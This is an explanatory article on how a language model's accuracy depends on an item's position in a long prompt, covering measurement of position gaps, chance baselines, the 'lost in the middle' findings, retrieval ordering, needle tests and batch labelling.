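# How a language model's errors depend on an item's position in a long prompt

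## How a position effect is defined and measured

A position effect is a change in a language model's results when a piece of text moves to a different place in the prompt but the text itself stays the same. For example, a person might paste forty customer reviews into one prompt and ask the model to label each one "positive" or "negative". The model may label a review less accurately when it is 23rd in the list than when it is first. In a 2023 experiment, models made poorer use of a document in the middle of a long prompt than of the same document at either end.

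An item is one unit that the model must handle, such as a review in the example, a document, a test question or an instruction. An item's position is its place in the order of items, and a prompt that holds many items is a multi-item prompt. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, and forty reviews of 100 tokens each take up 4,000 tokens of it. Attention is the operation by which a model, at each token, draws on information from other tokens with larger or smaller weights. It does not guarantee equal weight for every position. A reasoning model is one trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

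### Finding, answering for each, combining

The same forty reviews can make quite different demands on a model, and a position effect leaves a different trace under each.

Suppose a prompt contains 40 reviews, and the user asks which courier lost a parcel. Only one review mentions this and the other 39 are irrelevant, so a wrong answer points to a failure with that one review. A researcher can put the review at position 1, then at 10, then at 20, and measure how often the model answers correctly at each position.

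When a prompt asks for labels on forty reviews, the model must label each one, so a single prompt yields forty scores, and an error at position 23 appears as a wrong label on line 23. One prompt is weak evidence of a position effect, though, because the model may have mislabeled review 23 because it was sarcastic. Telling a position effect from a difficult review takes many prompts, with different reviews at position 23.

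If the user only wants to know whether most of the reviews are positive, the model must combine all the items into one answer. Researchers call this an aggregation task, and here a loss at one position is hardest to see. Suppose 22 reviews are positive and 18 are negative, and the last ten in the prompt have no influence on the answer. If the positive reviews come first, the first thirty contain 22 positive and 8 negative, and the model correctly reports a positive majority. If the negative reviews come first, the first thirty contain 18 negative and 12 positive, and the model reports a negative majority. Either prompt alone would show only a right or wrong answer, so researchers must compare the two orders to detect the loss at the end of the list.

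### Curves, gaps and invariance

Accuracy plotted against position gives a position curve. Take a model that finds the relevant document 78% of the time when it stands first among twenty, then 71%, 66% and 69% at three places further in, and 75% when it stands last. The position gap is the best of these values minus the worst, here 12 percentage points. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, write it as

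$$\Delta = \max_{\pi} e_{\pi} - \min_{\pi} e_{\pi}$$

where $e_{\pi}$ is the average score when the items stand in order $\pi$.

The names for the two ends of such a curve come from memory research. People recalling a list remember its first items (the primacy effect) and its last items (the recency effect) better than those in the middle. In *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, participants rehearsed aloud. They rehearsed the early words most, and they were also likely to recall the words they had been rehearsing just before the test. When applied to language models, the two terms describe only the curve and do not imply that rehearsal explains it.

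Researchers also measure different things under these names. Guo and Vosoughi (2024), in *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, had models pick a label from a shuffled list and recorded a primacy effect when the first third of the list drew more than 40% of the choices. They set that threshold from their own observations because the literature had no standard criterion. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, subtract accuracy in the middle from accuracy at the first position to get primacy, and from accuracy at the last position to get recency. For the curve above, that gives 12 and 9 points. Their measure of "lost in the middle" is the sum of the two, 21 points, and it counts as zero unless accuracy at both ends is higher than in the middle. The same bias can produce both a preference and an accuracy difference,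 since a model that picks the first option whenever it is unsure will also score best when the first option is right.

Permutation invariance means that reordering the items does not change the answer. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, treat it as necessary but not sufficient for reliable aggregation. A program that answered "positive" for every set of reviews would be invariant but would not aggregate them reliably.

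Li and colleagues use a looser criterion, under which the average score should stay about the same whatever the order. Averages can hide a good deal of movement. The flip rate, which is the share of items whose decision changes between two arrangements of the prompt, picks that movement up. For decisions with two possible outcomes, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, give the relation

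$$F = e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB}$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are now the error rates under the two arrangements and $e_{AB}$ is the share of items that come out wrong under both. If each arrangement produces 30% errors, the difference in accuracy is zero. The flip rate can still be anything from 0, when the errors fall on the same items, to 60%, when they never do.

### The standard design

Most experiments on position follow the same steps, with variations:

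1. Choose a set of items with known correct answers and keep the set fixed.
2. Give each item to the model alone and record the result, the single-item baseline.
3. Build several versions of the prompt that differ only in order. If the model has to find one item, move that item and leave the others in their relative order. If it has to combine all of them, rearrange the whole set.
4. Run every version with the same wording and settings, and score the answers.
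5. Repeat this with many sets, then compare the average scores by position or by order.

The choice of rearrangements in step 3 can strongly affect the measured position effect. In March 2026, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados asked models for counts and sums over as many as 2,000 short texts (*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*). Randomly reshuffling the texts twice barely changed the success rates. In October, they asked models which of two labels was in the majority and sorted the texts by label, for example with the whole majority at the start or in the middle. All fifteen models showed position gaps of at least 40 points.

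The two results are compatible, though the comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ. Random shuffling spreads both labels across the whole prompt, so a model that misses texts in the middle loses about as many of one label as of the other. If the model skips the same twenty positions each time, an exact count is also wrong in every order. A steady success rate under random shuffling is therefore weak evidence that the model weighs all positions equally.

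### What else changes along with position

Item difficulty is the most obvious confound. If the long and ambiguous reviews come last, accuracy will fall towards the end even if position has no effect. Moving the same items through every position removes most of this problem. Testing each item alone removes the rest, since an error on a text that the model labels correctly by itself must come from something about the multi-item prompt. In the March study, Chen and colleagues kept only texts that every model under comparison had labelled correctly alone, and dropped any model that did not average above 95% on single texts. For the October study, they kept texts that two particular models had both classified correctly, which gives less assurance that the other thirteen could label them correctly alone.

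The single-item baseline also separates a position effect from a general loss of accuracy. A model might label 98% of reviews correctly one at a time and 85% at every position in a prompt of forty. Combining the reviews lowers this model's accuracy by 13 points, but its position curve is flat, so it shows no position effect.

Filtering leaves the clear cases, so experiments on pre-checked items probably understate how much position matters for the borderline cases that people most want help with. Xie and Alanwar found far more changed decisions on ambiguous material, such as possibly harmful comments and short exam answers, than on star ratings for reviews.

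Prompt length is harder to separate from position. Only a prompt with at least 40 items has a fortieth position, so comparing item 10 in a short prompt with item 40 in a long one mixes the effects of position and length. More items also mean more tokens. To separate the effects of item count and token count, Chen and colleagues padded each text with irrelevant sentences, which raised the average text length from about 136 tokens to 326 while the number of texts stayed the same. Success rates remained broadly similar, which suggests that the number of items lowered them more than the number of tokens did.

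A position effect can also reflect an item's distance from the question. When the question comes last, the first item is also the farthest from it, so a plain position curve doesn't separate the effect of being first from the effect of distance. Veseli and colleagues placed a relevant passage at the start, middle or end of inputs that filled between 6% and 100% of the context window. When the input filled up to about half the window, accuracy was higher at the start and end than in the middle. In fuller windows, accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, and accuracy was highest nearest the end. The shape of the curve may therefore change with input length. To isolate distance, a researcher can insert filler between the last item and the question, which leaves every item's rank in the list unchanged.

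When a model answers every item in a prompt, it usually answers them in order, so the twenty-third answer is for the twenty-third item. A drop in accuracy at position 23 could then come from reading the prompt or from writing a long output. Asking for the answers in a different order would help separate these two causes.

A language model's earlier answers also complicate the measurement, because they are part of the context when it writes each new one. Xie and Alanwar tested this by stopping a model just before it wrote one verdict and replacing its earlier verdicts with those from another batch, while leaving the item texts unchanged. Between 7% and 23% of the decisions changed. An apparent position effect can therefore be partly an effect of the model's earlier answers, and the neighbouring items also have a separate influence.

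### How large a gap chance alone produces

Even with all of this under control, measured accuracies scatter. Imagine a model that answers 70% of questions correctly wherever the relevant document stands, so that position has no effect at all, and a researcher who asks 500 questions at each of five positions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the scatter in each measured accuracy, is

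$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205$$

or about 2 points. The position gap takes the highest of the five accuracies and subtracts the lowest, so it seeks out the scatter at its widest. For five independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected distance between the largest and the smallest is 2.326 standard deviations, a constant that SAS's *D2 Function* computes for use in industrial quality control. Multiplying 2.05 by 2.326 gives an expected gap of about 4.8 points, from chance alone.

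This calculation assumes a fresh set of 500 questions at each position, but most experiments reuse the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the particular questions in the test, from prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Reusing questions reduces the data noise in the gap, because an unusually hard set lowers all five accuracies together and its effect largely cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from another.

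Suppose the outcomes at any two positions correlate at 0.8, which in this example means that the two positions disagree on about 8% of the questions, or 42 of the 500. The difference in accuracy between two positions then has a fifth of the variance it would have if the outcomes were independent, so the expected gap is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.2}$ and falls to about 2.1 points.

The number of positions matters too, since more draws leave more room for an extreme one:

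| Positions tested | Expected chance gap, separate questions | Expected chance gap, same questions, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 4.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 20 | 7.7 points | 3.4 points |

*Expected gaps for 500 questions per position and a true accuracy of 70% everywhere.*

A gap from a study with twenty positions is thus not directly comparable with one from a study with two. The "lost in the middle" measure that Veseli and colleagues use is also biased upward, because it replaces negative values with zero and so averages above zero even for a model with no position effect. A difference between positions chosen in advance, such as first minus middle, averages zero for such a model and is easier to interpret.

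The noise in a real experiment is often larger than these figures. Forty labels from one prompt are not independent, since one bad generation can spoil many of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for this dependence. According to *evalci* (2026), these can be more than three times as large as the naive ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the same held for a position experiment, the chance gap would be 3.5 to 5.3 points rather than 2.1.

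Decisions also change for reasons other than position. Xie and Alanwar found that renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction changed up to 8.4% of decisions about harmful comments and exam answers. A flip rate under reordering is hard to interpret without a baseline of this kind.

In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked two older OpenAI models whether the sentences in 1,725 pairs were paraphrases, then swapped the two sentences. With no worked examples in the prompt, the swap lowered GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.74 to 0.72, while GPT-4o mini's stayed at 0.67. With examples, GPT-4o mini's rose from 0.65 to 0.66. The paper gives no error bars for these changes, but an accuracy of 70% on that many pairs would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so chance could explain most of them. When the models had to choose between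 two long answers to a question, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.56 to 0.51 without examples and from 0.55 to 0.48 with them, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The October study by Chen and colleagues found far larger gaps but used far fewer runs, about thirty per model for each sorted order. If the runs were independent and accuracy was 70%, chance alone would produce an expected gap of a little over 20 points across seven orders with so few runs. Gaps of 90 points are far larger than that, and a gap of 40 points is still well above it, though it is weaker evidence than it looks.

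The study by Li and colleagues is the closest to the worked example, using the same 500 questions per language at each of five positions. Their smallest model had a gap of 6.8 points in English, well beyond the example's 2.1. Their six larger models had gaps between 2.1 and 2.8 points, about what a model with no position effect would show if its accuracy and correlation were near those assumed here. A gap of that size is not by itself evidence of a position effect. Finding the same curve in many models would be better evidence, and Li and colleagues report a U shape for most of theirs, although results from models that answer the same questions are not fully independent.

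## One relevant document among twenty

Li and colleagues, who used 500 questions per language, took their design from the experiment that gave the "lost in the middle" effect its name. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models use a long prompt when only one part of it matters. Search assistants face this situation all the time. A program called a retriever ranks the texts in a collection by their relevance to a question, and the model answers from perhaps the top ten or twenty. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

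### The 2023 experiment

Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. They added distractors, Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens that a retriever ranked as highly relevant but that lacked the answer. Each prompt held 10, 20 or 30 documents followed by the question. For each number of documents, they changed only the position of the paragraph with the answer. They counted a response as correct if it contained any accepted answer.

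In the closed-book baseline, the model saw no documents and had to answer from memory. In the oracle baseline, which is the single-item baseline for this task, it saw only the document with the answer.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gap | No documents | Right document alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 22.0 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
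| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 16.1 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 4.5 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 4.2 | 48.3 | 76.1 |

*Accuracy in percent with twenty documents, by the position of the one that contains the answer. The gap is in percentage points.*

With the right document in tenth place among twenty, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 53.8%, slightly worse than with no documents. The gap between its scores at the best and worst positions also grew with the number of documents, from 15.6 points with ten to 22.0 with twenty.

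The other curves look less like a U. LongChat-13B, an open model, did much better when the right document came first and recovered only a little when it came last. The scores of MPT-30B-Instruct, also open, and Anthropic's Claude-1.3 varied by less than 5 points across positions. With 2,655 questions at each position, chance would produce a gap of only a point or two, so these small gaps are probably real. But for both models, position mattered less than the presence of the other documents. MPT-30B-Instruct scored 81.9% with the right document alone and 56.3% at its best position among twenty, a drop of more than 25 points.

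The U-shaped accuracy curve remained when Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. They tested this because models might have learned to expect search results in order of relevance, and so to give the most weight to the first one. Shuffling lowered accuracy slightly at the start and raised it slightly elsewhere. The curve also stayed U-shaped when they replaced the retrieved distractors with random Wikipedia documents, which made the task easier. GPT-4, which they tested on 500 of the questions, scored higher than the other models but had a similar curve. Among Meta's Llama 2 models, the smallest was more accurate only at the end of the prompt, while the two larger ones were more accurate at both ends.

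A second test used almost no natural language. The prompt listed 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the value for one key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst on pairs in the middle. With 300 pairs, the long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45.6% at its worst position. Position therefore affected even exact lookup in some models. With 140 pairs and the right one at the start, LongChat-13B tended to write code for finding the value instead of giving it, so its low score there is weak evidence about whether it could find the pair.

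Stating the question before the data as well as after it raised accuracy on the lookup test from 45.6% to 100%. These models process text from left to right, so when the question comes only at the end, they process every pair before reaching the information about which one matters. The same change had little effect on the document test, where accuracy rose slightly when the relevant document was at the very start and fell slightly when it was elsewhere.

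### The same test on newer models

In October 2026 Li and colleagues repeated the twenty-document test on eight models, again placing the answer in the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th document. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest whose size is known, DeepSeek-V4, has 1.6 trillion. The questions came from MLQA, a question-answering dataset with parallel versions in several languages. All the gaps below come from models running without reasoning mode.

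| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
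| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

*Position gaps in percentage points, from Li and colleagues.*

In English, the gap between positions fell from 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 2.1 for GPT-5.2, which is no more than the chance gap calculated earlier. Under the same assumptions, a model with no position effect would show a gap above 3.5 points about one time in twenty. Only the smallest model clearly exceeds that threshold in English, but across all four languages 17 of the 32 gaps do, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Accuracy may be lower and outcomes less correlated outside English, which would raise the threshold. At 50% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, it would be about 5.5 points, and both DeepSeek models would still exceed it in Arabic. So the effect is hard to detect in large models in English, but it probably persists in at least one other language.

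Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have smaller gaps. Most of the reduction occurs between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4 have the same average gap, 4.1 points, although DeepSeek-V4 is about two hundred times the size.

The comparison with 2023 is also imperfect because Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the dataset, whereas Liu and colleagues chose passages on the same subject as the question. A random passage about a football club is easy to dismiss when the question concerns a chemist. Random distractors therefore make the newer test easier, but they can't account for the whole change, because the 2023 models still showed a U shape with them. The newer test also lacks a closed-book baseline. A model can give an answer it learned in training wherever the document stands, which flattens the curve even if the model is no better at using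 the documents. The gaps are small only when one document matters, since Chen and colleagues found gaps of at least 40 points on a task in which every item counts.

Reasoning flattened the curves further for DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, though it used many more tokens per answer. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly at more positions with reasoning than without. In 38% of them, the non-reasoning version had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in another 28% it had not cited the most relevant one. They found no clear explanation for the remaining third. We can learn more from this analysis about why reasoning raises accuracy than about why it flattens the curve, because a question qualified if reasoning helped at any of the five positions, including the first.

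The same study also moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions, which measures a different bias, the preference for an option because of its place or label. The options are short and close to the question, so they are easy to keep track of. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from (A) to (B), with five worked examples and no written reasoning. When it was asked to think step by step, without examples, the gap was only 5.1 points. Accuracy was generally highest when the correct answer came first, so the curve is not a U. The two biases can also differ in size within one model. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on multiple choice and 2.7 on documents.

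The effect is clearer when documents include images. *BERAG* (2026) reports a test of 256 visual questions, each with twenty documents, in which the relevant document was moved through five bands of four positions. Qwen2-VL, an older model that reads both images and text, did poorly when the relevant document was in positions 5 to 12. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, was more accurate overall but still had a strong bias toward the first four positions.

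The larger gaps outside English might come from the languages or from the models. *Position of Uncertainty* (Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) compared two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions in each of English, Russian, German, Hindi and Vietnamese. The relevant text came first, in the middle or last among 5, 10 or 15 texts. The study found that the pattern depended mainly on the model, with some variation between languages. Qwen2.5-7B favored late positions, so not all such models favor the start. Two models are weak evidence for a general rule, though. The questions also came from three datasets, so some of the variation between languages may be due to the datasets.

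### How full the context window is

The U shape has not appeared consistently in studies of longer prompts, and some that used around 100,000 tokens found no dip in the middle. Veseli and colleagues proposed that the share of the context window that a prompt fills matters more than its length in tokens. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt contained a small puzzle surrounded by irrelevant text. In one puzzle, the model was told that Samantha is younger than Julie and Julie is younger than Julian, and had to decide whether Samantha is younger than Julian.

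The dip in accuracy for items in the middle was deepest when the prompt filled between a quarter and two fifths of the context window, and it faded once the prompt filled more than half. When the window was full, Llama-3-70B reasoned best about a puzzle at the end, less well about one in the middle and worst about one at the start. *HELMET* (2024) reports a similar pattern from a test that placed the needed fact at six depths in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models mostly did best when the fact was near the end, and in long prompts they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start.

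The 2023 results fit this account badly. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, with windows of about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Twenty documents came to about 2,950 tokens, or about 72% of the smaller window and 18% of the larger. If the share of the window decided the shape, the version with the smaller window should have lost much of its advantage at the start. Yet the two versions were within 0.3 points of each other at all five positions, and both did best by far when the relevant document came first. Perhaps they shared most of their training, in which case the advertised window is a poor guide to the lengths a model learned to handle. The general idea could then still hold, but it would be harder to apply, because developers publish the window but don't always publish the training lengths.

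Veseli and colleagues also tested whether position interferes with finding a fact or with reasoning about it. They paired each puzzle with an easier question whose answer is stated in a single sentence. When a model got the easier question right, it solved the puzzle 72 to 82% of the time, and its accuracy depended much less on position. When it got the easier question wrong, it solved the puzzle 35 to 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing on a true-or-false question, and its accuracy dipped markedly in the middle of the prompt. Most of the position effect in these puzzles therefore seems to come from failures to find the fact. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) points out that position matters more for questions that need facts from several documents, because overlooking one fact can make the whole chain of reasoning fail.

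### Attempts to flatten the curve

One remedy is to train on prompts in which the answer can be anywhere. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes training Mistral-7B, an open model, on synthetic questions about segments of about 128 tokens within prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting model lost much less information from the middle. But in the *BERAG* experiment, two standard fine-tuning methods did not remove Qwen2-VL's dip. Another method did remove it by combining evidence from the documents with a formula that ignores their order, which guarantees identical scores wherever the relevant document appears.

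Telling the model which document is relevant has given mixed results. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* cites an earlier study in which instructing the model to attend to a document by its number could recover answers from the middle of the prompt. Menschikov and colleagues instead put a relevance score in front of each text, 1 for the right one and 0 for the rest, and accuracy fell in all five languages. Their prompt also told the model to decline if no text scored high enough, which may have caused some unnecessary refusals. Both methods are of limited practical use, since a system that already knows which document holds the answer has little reason to send the other nineteen.

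### With a real retriever

A real system has only the retriever's ranking to indicate which documents are relevant, so the easiest remedy is to put the highest-ranked documents in the positions the model uses most accurately. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* that this gains almost nothing, because a real retriever also ranks misleading passages highly.

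In one study, a passage counted as a hard distractor if it lacked the answer but a model, given the passage and the question and allowed to decline, still answered more than 80% of the time. In a controlled test with five passages, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 82.7% with the relevant passage last and 79.0% with it second, the worst position. Position mattered similarly for hard distractors, which lowered accuracy more at the ends of the prompt than in the middle. A hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average when placed third and by about 7 when placed last.

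Retrievers based on text embeddings, which compare meanings rather than words, put at least one hard distractor in the top ten for more than 60% of the questions. An arrangement that moves the top-ranked passages to the best positions therefore promotes misleading passages along with useful ones. Cuconasu and colleagues compared five arrangements of the top five passages, including two that they designed around the measured curves:

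| Model | Ranking order | Reversed | Shuffled | Relevant passages favored | Distractors disfavored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

*Accuracy in percent with the strongest of four retrieval set-ups, averaged over three sets of 500 questions.*

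No arrangement differed significantly from shuffling, which supports the claim that clever reordering is not worth the effort, at least for five passages. It is weaker support for the broader claim that position hardly matters in practice, because the controlled gap was at most about 5 points, which left little for a good arrangement to recover. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22-point gap with twenty documents would have been a harder test. The significance tests also compared each arrangement with shuffling, not the best with the worst. For Qwen 2.5 7B, plain ranking order was 3.2 points below the best arrangement. Chance would typically give a gap of a little over 1 point across five arrangements of the same 1,500 questions, if the outcomes correlate as strongly as in the earlier example. Someone who keeps the retriever's order may therefore lose some accuracy, though the other three retrieval set-ups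 showed differences of at most 1.5 points for that model.

The size of the gap in controlled tests depends on the choice of distractors. *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* (2025) tested four models with three kinds of distractor. The position effect varied with the kind of distractor and the number of documents, and was not confined to the middle. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis and colleagues (2026) found that passages that compete with the right one lower answer quality, beyond any effect of the length they add.

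A July 2026 reproduction, *Lost in the Evidence?*, gives further reason to question the claim. Gabín, Perez and Parapar (2026) repeatedly drew subsets of different sizes from their test questions and found that a small set can hide or exaggerate an effect of document order. This is to be expected, because chance gaps grow as the number of questions falls. For a model with no position effect, cutting 500 questions to 50 raises the expected gap from 2.1 points to about 6.7, enough to imitate a moderate effect or hide a small one. They recommend adding questions until the trend stops changing, then using that same set for all later comparisons.

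Gabín, Perez and Parapar then re-examined a recent industry study of RAG and traced discrepancies in its findings to limited topic coverage and the use of language models as judges. Both criticisms apply to the experiment by Cuconasu and colleagues, who used 500 questions from each benchmark and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade the answers. With real retrieval, Gabín, Perez and Parapar found that the effects of document order and number depend strongly on the quality of the retriever and the choice of model. They agree with Cuconasu and colleagues that results from idealized prompts do not always carry over to working systems. But their results weaken the case for calling the effect of position "marginal" in general, since testing four models and two prompt sizes cannot establish that for other combinations.

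The newest models lose far more accuracy when the retriever misses a needed page than they could lose from the order of the pages. *VELD-QA* (2026), a dataset of questions about long illustrated documents, compares answers from exactly the right pages with answers from the three pages that a retriever ranks highest. When those three included everything needed, the Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lost 1.9 to 4.2 points. When a needed page was missing, they lost 35 to 39. The order of the three pages can account for no more than the smaller loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model from Google, lost 19.9 points even with every needed page present, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it, so it had found the page and the other pages interfered with reading it.

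### Needle tests on the newest models

Three pages or twenty short documents fill very little of a million-token context window. For prompts that long, developers mostly rely on needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which they hide a fact (the needle) at some depth in a long irrelevant text and ask the model for it. Varying the depth shows how accuracy changes with position. Many recent models find a single needle so reliably that researchers have moved on to harder versions.

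Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, describe one such test, MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The prompt is a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, such as asking for a poem about tapirs. The model must then reproduce one of the poems, say the second, preceded by a given code. A program scores how closely the text matches the original, and a response without the code scores zero. The model must both find a text and keep count of similar ones, so a low score does not show which of the two went wrong.

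The leaderboard compares ten models on MRCR and four other long-context tasks, with 100 cases per task and prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. A hundred cases are enough to rank models roughly but too few to show how accuracy varies with position. If they were split evenly by which fifth of the prompt contains the relevant item, each fifth would have 20 cases, and an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

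Scores for models from late 2026 are high. The software developer Simon Willison reports that on the version of MRCR with eight identical requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% for prompts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% for prompts of 512,000 to a million. On GraphWalks, a test in which a model follows links through a graph written out in the prompt, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Its predecessor Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1 at the same lengths. The website Agentpedia gives these GraphWalks figures from Anthropic's system card, the document that accompanies a model's release.

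All of these figures are averages for a given prompt length, with no breakdown by position. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score rules out a weak position on that test, but the 96.3% score does not. If all the lost points fell in the same fifth of the prompt, the score there would be about 81.5%, whereas evenly spread losses would mean no position effect. Claude Mythos 5's drop of almost 12 points is even harder to interpret, because following links draws on many parts of the prompt at once and a longer graph may simply be a harder problem.

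## A separate verdict for each item in a batch

Only one item matters in a needle test, but a company that screens comments for abuse needs a verdict on every comment. It usually puts many comments in one prompt to save money, because each request repeats the same instructions and worked examples, which are often much longer than the comment itself.

### From six items to a thousand

Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023), in *Batch Prompting*, proposed that several items share one set of instructions. Suppose a prompt contains $K$ worked examples and $b$ items, all about equally long. Putting the items together raises their share of the text from

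$$\frac{1}{K+1} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{b}{K+b}$$

Suppose a prompt contains 12 examples, and each example or item is one unit long. Putting six items in the prompt instead of one reduces the text the model processes per item from 13 units to 3, and raises the items' share of the prompt from a thirteenth to a third.

Cheng and colleagues tested batches of two to six items on ten datasets with Codex, an early OpenAI model. Changes in accuracy ranged from +3.0 to −4.0 points, with drops on six of the ten datasets. These figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy because they use the best batch size for each dataset. Accuracy mostly fell as batches grew, and it fell more for longer items. Grouping similar items together didn't help. Cheng and colleagues suspected that mistakes on the first items in a batch led to mistakes on later ones.

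Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024), in *BatchPrompt*, tested batches of up to 160 items. They also rotated each batch so that every item appeared in every position, to check whether position matters. Accuracy varied by position for both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, but they used only about 320 questions per dataset, and chance alone would produce a gap of several points across 16 or 32 positions.

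The loss from large batches is much clearer. The table shows results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that each come with a passage:

| Items per prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one order | GPT-3.5-Turbo, vote over nine | GPT-4, one order | GPT-4, vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8 | – | 90.6 | – |
| 16 | 77.5 | 81.3 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| 32 | 70.0 | 77.8 | 87.8 | 90.9 |
| 64 | – | – | 72.8 | 86.3 |

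*Accuracy in percent, from Lin and colleagues.*

One remedy is to run the same batch in several shuffled orders and give each item the answer that comes up most often. A mistake that depends on one particular order should rarely recur in the others, so the correct answer should usually win the vote. With voting, GPT-4 in batches of 32 recovered all the accuracy it had lost to batching. It scored 0.3 points higher than it did on single items, but that difference amounts to one question. GPT-3.5-Turbo recovered less than half of its loss at that batch size. Voting can't correct an error that the model makes in most orders, and a weaker model makes more of those errors.

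Running a batch in nine orders also takes nine times as many input tokens as running it in one. To reduce that number, Lin and colleagues had the model mark each answer as confident or not, and took an item out of the vote once it had received the same confident answer twice in a row. With this rule and batches of 32, BoolQ needed just over a quarter of the input tokens that single-item prompts use.

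Newer models can handle larger batches, at least as measured by accuracy. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight commercial models label 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. Six of the models lost less than 2 points of accuracy in batches of 100, while token costs fell by about 84%. The exceptions were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches. On one of the four labeling tasks, naming a tweet's topic, several models improved as batches grew, possibly because the other tweets show where one category ends and the next begins. Pipal and colleagues conclude that batches of 25 to 100 are safe for most current models.

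Results were similar for medical abstracts. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) asked four models which of 790 abstracts were relevant to a review of stem cell treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 98% of the relevant ones when all 790 were in a single prompt. GPT-5 mini found 88% in batches of 200 but 48% in batches of 400.

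### Steady accuracy, changing verdicts

Both studies kept the items in one shuffled order. Their accuracy figures therefore don't measure the flip rate, which is how many abstracts or tweets would have received a different verdict elsewhere in the list or alongside different items.

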